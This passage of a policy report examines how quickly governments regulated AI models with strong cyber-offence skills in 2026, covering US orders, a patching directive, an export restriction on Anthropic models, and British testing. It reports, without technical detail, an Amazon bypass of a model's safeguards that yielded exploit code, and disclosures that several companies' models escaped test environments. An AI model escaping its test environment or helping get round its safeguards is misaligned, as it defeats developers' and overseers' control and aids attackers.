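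A researcher who recorded those eight states as "more than six years" could have found the correct median in 2009, because more than half the states had already acted. The average can't be calculated until the last state acts. The median is therefore the better measure when some governments have yet to respond. If fewer than half have acted, a researcher can report only that the median is longer than the time elapsed so far.

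Governments may also have different starting dates, so that some have had less time to act than others. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the shares that held out each time someone acted:

share still without a rule = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here d is the number of governments that act at a given lag, and n is the number that had not acted before then and had been observed for at least that long. For example, among five governments, one acts after 4 months, another acts after 10, one has been observed for only 6 months without acting, and two have gone a year without acting. The estimated share that has still not acted after 10 months is (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/3), or 53%. Averaging only the two governments that acted would give 7 months, which makes governments look faster than they are.

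### Older laws and empty announcements

A government may not need a new law. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can enforce a general duty, dating from 1970, to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how OSHA used this duty in 2009 to cite a retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death. Prosecutors can likewise use hacking laws from the 1980s against someone who breaks into a computer with an AI agent's help. In such cases the useful date is when officials first apply the old law to the new problem. Coverage has to be checked separately for each problem, because a law against break-ins, for example, does not determine who may publish a model's weights.

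Announcements can also lead a tracker to record a response that has not happened. In May 2026, Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a policy research centre, reported that the White House was considering whether to require companies to vet frontier models with the government before release, but had postponed an expected executive order because of internal disagreement.

Even a law in force may change little. State breach laws took effect at different times, so Vaaler and Greenwood could compare the changes in each state after its law took effect with changes in other states. They found no significant fall in the number of breaches or records exposed between 2005 and 2019, and suggest that inconsistent standards and poor public information may explain this. Legislators took 15 years to extend these laws to the whole country, and on this evidence the laws did not achieve their main aim.

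### How long rules took in earlier cases

Few researchers have measured the time from a technological event to a rule. *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes posted on the forum LessWrong in 2013, says that most of the research covers industries that were already heavily regulated, and tries to estimate the lag in some other cases. A reader added the aviation case.

| Technology | Starting event | Rule | Lag |
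|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 23 years |
| Phone and computer hacking | First free calls by tone device, mid-1960s | US hacking laws, mid-1980s | About 20 years |
| Self-driving cars | Several cars finish DARPA's desert race, 2005 | Nevada law, 2011 | 6 years |
| High-speed share trading | Becomes possible, 1998 | Trading halts, June 2010 | 12 years |
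| High-speed share trading | "Flash crash", 6 May 2010 | The same trading halts | 35 days |

The last two rows date the same rule from different starting events, which is why one gives 12 years and the other five weeks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission could act within five weeks partly because it already supervised the exchanges, they already had a system for halting trading, and it did not need a new law. However, all the cases in the table were hand-picked and ended in a rule, so they have the censoring problem too.

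Studies of US agencies have larger samples but start counting much later. GAO examined 58 significant safety standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. GAO counted from when OSHA first publicly indicated that it was working on a standard, so the figure leaves out the time the hazard had existed before that. It also leaves out unfinished standards, including one on silica dust that OSHA had been working on since 1997. Adding the three unfinished standards that GAO names, at the ages they had reached by 2012, raises the average only slightly, to a minimum of about 96 months.

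Congress or the courts had set time frames for nine of the 58 standards. These took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. Deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedural steps. OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but it had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble.

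Legal scholars disagree about whether American rulemaking in general has slowed down. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) matched 2,792 rules proposed by the Interior Department between 1950 and 1990 to their final versions. The department's output rose by more than half after the mid-1970s, by which time critics say courts, presidents and Congress had clogged the process, and Yackee and Yackee found that it still finished rules relatively quickly. The law professor Richard Pierce replied in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that many experts on particular agencies consider the delays a serious problem.

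Yackee and Yackee measure from the formal proposal, which at OSHA would have missed 54 of the 93 months. *Handmaidens of the legislature* covers an earlier part of the process. It takes 348 laws that gave the Interior Department power to make rules and matches them with the draft rules that followed. None of these methods covers the whole period from a new technology to an enforceable rule, so their figures are better read as parts of the total lag.

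For AI, *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* counts regulatory events between 2015 and 2025, which rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1.00 a month afterwards. This is good evidence that governments became more active. However, the count does not measure how long governments took to respond, and it gives a minor notice the same weight as a major law.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

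The idea that law falls behind technology is much older than current concerns about AI. Legal scholars call this lag the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In its introduction, Andrew Askland observes that privacy rules often describe a technology as it was before it changed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a recent example. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but developers can now also improve results by using more computation when a model runs.

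Gary Marchant recommends soft law as a practical answer, meaning guidelines and voluntary commitments that courts do not enforce. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, he concedes that it may be the worst form of governance "except for all the others". The White House Accord fits this approach. Governments can sign such agreements in months, but companies can also withdraw from them.

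David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that while a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For open-weight models, control at that stage is impossible.

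Genus and Stirling argue that later writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but overlook much of the rest of his work. These writers adopt his preference for decisions that people can correct, but undervalue his other remedies, such as keeping options open. For example, a developer that holds back a model's weights for a month can still publish them afterwards. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a mathematical model in which a firm learns about a technology's dangers partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. In that model, the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how much the firm may scale up in a given time, adjusted as new information arrives. A cap on one firm would do little about competitors that the regulator cannot control.

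### Whether slower rules are better

A short response lag is not necessarily a success. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies repeatedly frighten legislators into writing rules before they understand the problem. Such rules can lock in early guesses and favour large companies, which can afford to comply and to lobby. Dickinson would rely mostly on general laws on fraud, injury and contracts, which courts can adapt to new cases.

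Dickinson's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators rushed it through to head off a stricter ballot measure, relying partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson describes the law as vague, with exceptions that favoured the industry and costs that fell more heavily on small firms. But lobbyists also shape laws that take years to pass, so this one example cannot show that the rush caused these flaws.

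*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that calls for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It proposes that the first rules on AI should produce the missing evidence. In the simulation in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony*, passing a law a year earlier cut the modelled social burden by 64%, while shortening its two-year rollout by a year cut it by 30%. Much of that difference comes from the simulation's set-up, because passing the law earlier brings the midpoint of the rollout forward by a year, while shortening the rollout brings it forward by only six months.

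The case for waiting to regulate is strongest when a later rule can still repair the damage. It is weak for the release of dangerous AI model weights, because a court cannot undo the release. A government can also act quickly by making a rule temporary at first. The trading halts of June 2010 began as a six-month pilot covering only some shares, so that the regulator could adjust and extend them after seeing how they worked.

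## The United States: emergency orders, voluntary agreements and state laws

In the six months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the US government took six main steps on AI models with strong cyber skills. Only one, a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, placed a legal duty on an AI company.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who had to comply | Days after Mythos Preview |
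|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to early testing | Nobody | 28 |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | 56 |
| 10 June | Directive on faster patching | Federal civilian agencies | 64 |
| 12 June | Order to cut off foreign nationals from two models | Anthropic | 66 |
| 4 August | White House presents its review framework to companies | Nobody | 119 |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nobody | 175 |

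California already had a law on frontier AI in force in April, but Congress had not passed one by early December.

### Testing agreements and the June executive order

The government took its first step through CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that also tests Chinese open-weight models after their release. On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let officials evaluate their new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic had already worked with US agencies on such tests for nearly two years. Early testing can reveal problems while the developer still has time to fix them, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, and CAISI has no power of its own to stop a release.

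In late May the White House abruptly postponed signing an executive order after it had already invited AI executives. President Trump's concerns included the draft's longer review period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order Trump signed on 2 June followed a nearly identical draft.

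The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention Mythos Preview, so the link between the two rests on timing and press accounts. Most of the order's deadlines concern defence. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, had 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its job is to keep groups from scanning the same code, check the flaws they find and decide which patches should come first. The order also tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

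The clearinghouse is the main federal measure against the backlog of unfixed flaws that AI has found. It also gives a financial department a leading role in software security, alongside CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). By the end of June, Anthropic had promised to take part.

For frontier models, the order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of cyber skill and a voluntary review. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered". A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Under the order, this period ends when the model is released to partners, which would normally happen before public release. Press reports often say it ends at public release. A separate clause prevents agencies from using the order as authority for compulsory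 licensing.

### Three days to patch

CISA published its directive eight days later. CISA (2026) describes Binding Operational Directive 26-04 as a way to fix high-risk flaws quickly while putting off the rest. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks. Agencies now have to consider four things about each flaw:

- whether the affected system is reachable from the internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used
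- whether an attacker can automate the exploit
- whether the exploit gives partial or total control of the system

CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in. According to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), three criteria are enough for the three-day deadline. Both accounts can be right if the check for intruders applies only to flaws that meet all four.

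CISA tested the criteria on one agency's vulnerabilities. About 1% would have needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could have waited for the next system update. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, therefore hopes that the directive will not add to agencies' work. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, welcomes the clearer rules but doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline.

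Agencies have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Counted from 10 June, that gives them until 7 December 2026. CISA had already demanded faster action in one case, when on Tuesday 27 October it gave agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

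This is a large change on paper, and CISA cited AI as part of the reason. Even three days may be too slow, because GLM-5.3 built each of its Firefox exploits within two days. The directive also doesn't bind private companies, such as banks and power companies, though CISA's acting director urged them to adopt similar practices.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the public and partner versions of one model, on Tuesday 9 June. The company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday.

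From then on, and until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to let any foreign national use it. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a report by Bloomberg journalists who saw a copy of the letter. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

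Americans lost access as well because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company therefore switched off both models for all customers, but its other models remained available.

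#### The legal basis

The letter is what export officials call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security did not have the letter's text and thought its most likely legal basis was a power to control exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

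The actual grounds were different. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get the item.

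Mayer Brown considers three parts of the order new. The department had previously treated a model's weights, but never the model itself, as something it could control. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks this power. Finally, the order covered all foreigners, including those in allied countries, while the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries.

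These objections to the order's reach are serious, but the department may still have been right about the danger. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave it some factual basis for concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The department lifted the order within weeks, so the case may never settle that question.

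#### The evidence behind it

The Commerce Department did not explain what prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the exploit succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model. If these results are right, the order denied attackers only what they could get from other models, including a Chinese one.

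On the public evidence, the bypass was real but narrow, though press reports said it opened up Fable 5's full ability to find zero-days and write exploits. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and its account shifted slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described only a few minor flaws that were already known and did not mention an exploit. Still, Anthropic's later account is specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict, and it names models that others can test.

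The Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government had now singled the company out. This is less convincing because officials also asked OpenAI, two weeks later, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so. But officials asked OpenAI before its launch, whereas Anthropic was threatened with prosecution three days after its own.

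#### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on the Monday after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted some users of Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

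| Group | Model | Access allowed again | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure | Mythos 5 | 26 June | 14 |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 | 26 June | 14 |
| Customers worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 |
| Other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion with the government on 30 June | At least 18 |

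News reports differ on how long the standoff lasted, from two weeks to about three. The controls themselves lasted 18 days. The last row of the table suggests that officials kept some influence over who received Mythos 5 after the formal restriction ended.

When access was restored, Fable 5 had a new classifier that Anthropic and the government had worked on. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the emergency order, although CAISI may have reached it only after the order.

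Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing power for research and quick warnings about serious bypasses. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft rates a bypass by how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, based on Anthropic's evidence. Officials had no agreed scale in June, so they had to judge the report's importance in a few days.

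### GLM-5.2, four days later

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in two steps, so reports give two release dates. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model from 13 June, the day after the order, and Z.ai published the weights on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). CAISI also dates the open-weight release to 16 June.

The order cannot have led Z.ai to develop GLM-5.2, because training a model with 753 billion parameters takes longer than a weekend. At most, it could have influenced which day Z.ai released the model, and there is no evidence that it did. GLM-5.2's cyber skills were only about equal to those of a closed model from February, so it was also no substitute for the model that Anthropic had switched off.

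If even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the behaviour in the Amazon report, GLM-5.2 very probably could too, and an attacker who downloaded its weights would have had no outside classifier to evade. An export order can switch off a closed American service within hours, but it cannot restrict weights that a Chinese company publishes. The restriction on Mythos 5 is easier to defend than the one on Fable 5 because no open-weight model came close to Mythos 5 that summer. However, most Mythos 5 users were defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted.

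### The voluntary review of closed models

The executive order gave the administration 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review. The administration had finished its framework by Tuesday 4 August, when officials went through it with companies at the White House. That was roughly on time, and about four months after Mythos Preview.

The White House did not publish the resulting framework, so its contents are known mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged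 companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so the review will probably catch problems late.

The exclusion of open-weight models seems to have been added at this stage, since the June order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models once a developer has released them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption.

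One argument for the exemption is that a voluntary review could never have covered the most worrying open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. American companies cooperate partly to stay on good terms with the government, and Chinese companies have little reason to care about that. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other measures officials have considered, including a trade blacklist, limits on hosting Chinese models in the United States and an official warning against using them, but none of these would stop a criminal abroad from running a copy of a model.

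That argument does not apply to American open-weight models, whose developers could cooperate. Reviewing these models before release is especially useful because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Critics also argue that the exemption favours China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration is more worried about a few closed American companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition. The exemption soon became relevant when the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, 24 days after the White House meeting.

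The secrecy also drew complaints. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy, and that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's opinion column *View* defends the secrecy, arguing that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private. This is a good reason to classify the test questions, but a weaker one for hiding which models the review covers, since a company has to know that to volunteer.

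### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Each company committed itself to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, including in cybersecurity, and keep them from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
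2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The part of the Accord about unintended break-ins followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had escaped test environments. The Accord therefore addresses accidents inside the companies more directly than misuse by outsiders, and it does not limit whom a company may give a model to.

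Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. The signatories accept that laws may eventually require the same steps, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House on 3 December gave the companies until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. If the companies meet both deadlines, the full arrangement will be in place 299 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The deadlines make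 it easier to notice a company that falls behind, but the Accord still provides no way to punish it.

### Three state laws

States have gone further than Congress in imposing duties on AI developers. California and New York both enacted their laws before Mythos Preview, in response to broader worries about frontier AI.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
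| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and a single incident threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An AI agent that shut down a regional power grid could qualify. A criminal who used a model to find a browser flaw and steal passwords probably would not, because a person directed the attack and the damage would rarely reach that level. The law also requires large developers to describe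 how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Stolen weights would give attackers the model's cyber skills without the usual delay.

New York's law is largely similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has already opened registration. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the Accord's audits, these will have legal force.

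None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, closed or open. Their revenue thresholds also exempt smaller companies from the main duties, however capable their models are. The laws should give officials better information about the largest American developers, but they will do little to slow the spread of cyber skills through open-weight models.

### Three federal proposals

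On 4 December 2026, three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
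- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

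All three would create a procedure in statute to replace the kind of improvised power that Lutnick used in June. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day of the order, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

These bills are unlikely to take effect soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, more than two years after Mythos Preview.

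### Whether defenders got enough help

The June order drew criticism because it restricted models while defenders needed them. For two weeks, even the American infrastructure operators that Anthropic had chosen for defensive work could not use Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for cutting each other off. An open-source security researcher worried that defenders without access to the best American models would be less able to anticipate new attacks as Chinese models improved.

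The government can reply that it had to act before it knew how serious the bypass was. A statute takes months and a public rule takes weeks, while a letter takes effect the same day. The department also reversed the order within 18 days, so its effects were temporary, while the effects of a serious leak of Mythos-level skills might have lasted. This is a reasonable case for briefly pausing Fable 5. It is less convincing as a case for pausing Mythos 5, because the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, or for restricting Anthropic's own staff, who needed access to fix the problem.

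The executive order devotes more of its text to defence than to the review of models, and CISA produced its patching directive in eight days, but most of the definite duties cover the government's own systems. For everyone else, the order directs CISA to "facilitate" access to tools and creates no new fund to pay for them. It directs the White House budget office only to check whether existing grant programmes have money available for developers of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Even with these tools, a rural hospital with no security staff would still need someone to install the patches.

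Security executives also doubted whether the government could manage the review of models. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary programmes can work if they create real accountability. She cited coordinated disclosure, which improved once companies had clear contacts, deadlines and legal protection for researchers. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurer Cowbell, thinks the government is not equipped to oversee frontier models alone and suggested a public-private body funded by AI companies and backed by regulators. Staff at such a body could already know the model when they judge a report like Amazon's, which might have spared vetted defenders some of the weeks they went without it.

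## Britain, the European Union, China and international bodies

Britain responded to Claude Mythos Preview sooner than the United States did, at least in public. By 15 April 2026, 20 days before the first American step, the British government had tested the model and written to business leaders about it. But it had only run tests and issued warnings, and a bill that would give ministers new powers was still before Parliament in October. The European Union and China already had binding rules on software flaws, drafted before AI could find flaws on its own.

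### Britain's tests and warnings

AISI could publish results within days because it had tracked models' cyber skills since 2023 and had its simulated networks ready. Its findings went straight into the ministers' open letter. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that AISI had found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested before. They also wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. (AISI's own post in May gave 4.7 months.)

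The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting and to get a certificate under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers basics such as updates and passwords. They also recommended a free service that warns companies of possible attacks. The government recommends the same steps against ordinary attackers, and they were sensible here because AISI had shown only that the model could attack weakly defended networks. All of this was voluntary, however, and a company that follows the advice still depends on its suppliers to fix their software.

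A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to the operators of essential services that it supervises, describing the model as only "incrementally more capable" than earlier ones at exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI's results partly support both descriptions, since they showed steady progress on single tasks and a much larger jump on long attacks.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with more technical advice on 1 May, 24 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argues that decades of insecure and outdated code contain many hidden flaws. As AI exposes them in quick succession, he says, organisations will have to install a rush of urgent updates, which he calls a patch wave.

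The NCSC told organisations to start with internet-facing systems and to prepare for more frequent updates. SQ Magazine reports that the agency also recommended installing updates by default, including those for embedded devices, and automatically where possible. Some old technology may have to be retired because nobody can secure it. The forecast held up well, as the CVE list gained almost four times as many records in October as in January, though it is unclear how much of the increase was due to AI.

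### Searching the government's own code

The British government also used frontier models on its own software. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan code that the government had already published. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint unit of the NCSC and the technology department, gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools.

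One team built a chain of six AI agents, each of which challenged the findings of the one before. A person then checked every line before passing a finding on. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the results to a model as leads. The model read the source code, and other agents checked whether several small flaws could combine into one attack.

The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time, which probably cost more because people had to check the results. Some findings were already known, and other protections made them harmless.

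The most serious findings were real, however. In one project that supports an important digital service, an outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change to make the project's automated system run commands. The attacker might then have stolen passwords and access tokens, or approved changes to the code.

Departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses by 15 June, when *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the results. Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the government had patched all 400-plus flaws, which goes further than the government's own account. A second phase was to extend the search to unpublished government code. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that two pilot schemes had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities by October.

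The organisers concluded that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. AISLE and other companies argued the same in the dispute over Mythos Preview, but the organisers' conclusion is weak evidence because they published no scores for individual models. Their warning that agents produce suspected flaws much faster than people can check them is better supported.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech on 12 October that the government's central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That is a large improvement if the figure holds across government, but it is weak evidence about the response to Mythos Preview, because Narayan credited the monitoring service and did not link the fall to AI. Eight days is also longer than the three days US agencies will have to fix the most dangerous flaws, and GLM-5.3 took at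 most two days to turn a published Firefox fix into an exploit.

### How AISI lost and regained access to American models

AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). But it has no legal right to test a model before release, so its work depends on the goodwill of companies that are mostly American.

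In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI a chance to test it. The apparent reason emerged on 25 September. The Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House wanted to be sure American models were secure before partners received them. A British official confirmed the request.

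Reports differ on whether the request explains the case of Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, while Business Standard reports that Anthropic gave no explanation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra despite the request.

The White House reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for a change. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October, and the Straits Times covered it in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption lasted about six weeks if it began with Mythos 5.1, or 16 days if measured from the first press reports of the request to the reports of its reversal.

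Six weeks is a substantial part of a head start that, for Mythos Preview, lasted less than five months. The episode also showed that Britain's fastest kind of response, AISI testing a new model within days, is possible only if the developer agrees and the US government does not object. The US government had already cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June, so this was the second time in four months that an American decision had affected British access.

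Members of the House of Lords want to put AISI's role into law. In an exchange published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or block dangerous models in Britain. This would give AISI more influence over companies that want British customers, but it could not force the US government to allow a model to be exported.

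### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government announced this bill in July 2024 and introduced it on 12 November 2025, almost five months before Mythos Preview. In its original form it therefore cannot be a response to that model. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) sets out the main changes it would make to rules from 2018 on essential services:

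- The rules would also cover medium and large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computers, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical.
- These organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours.
- Ministers could order specific protective measures against a threat to national security.
- Fines for serious breaches would depend on a company's turnover.

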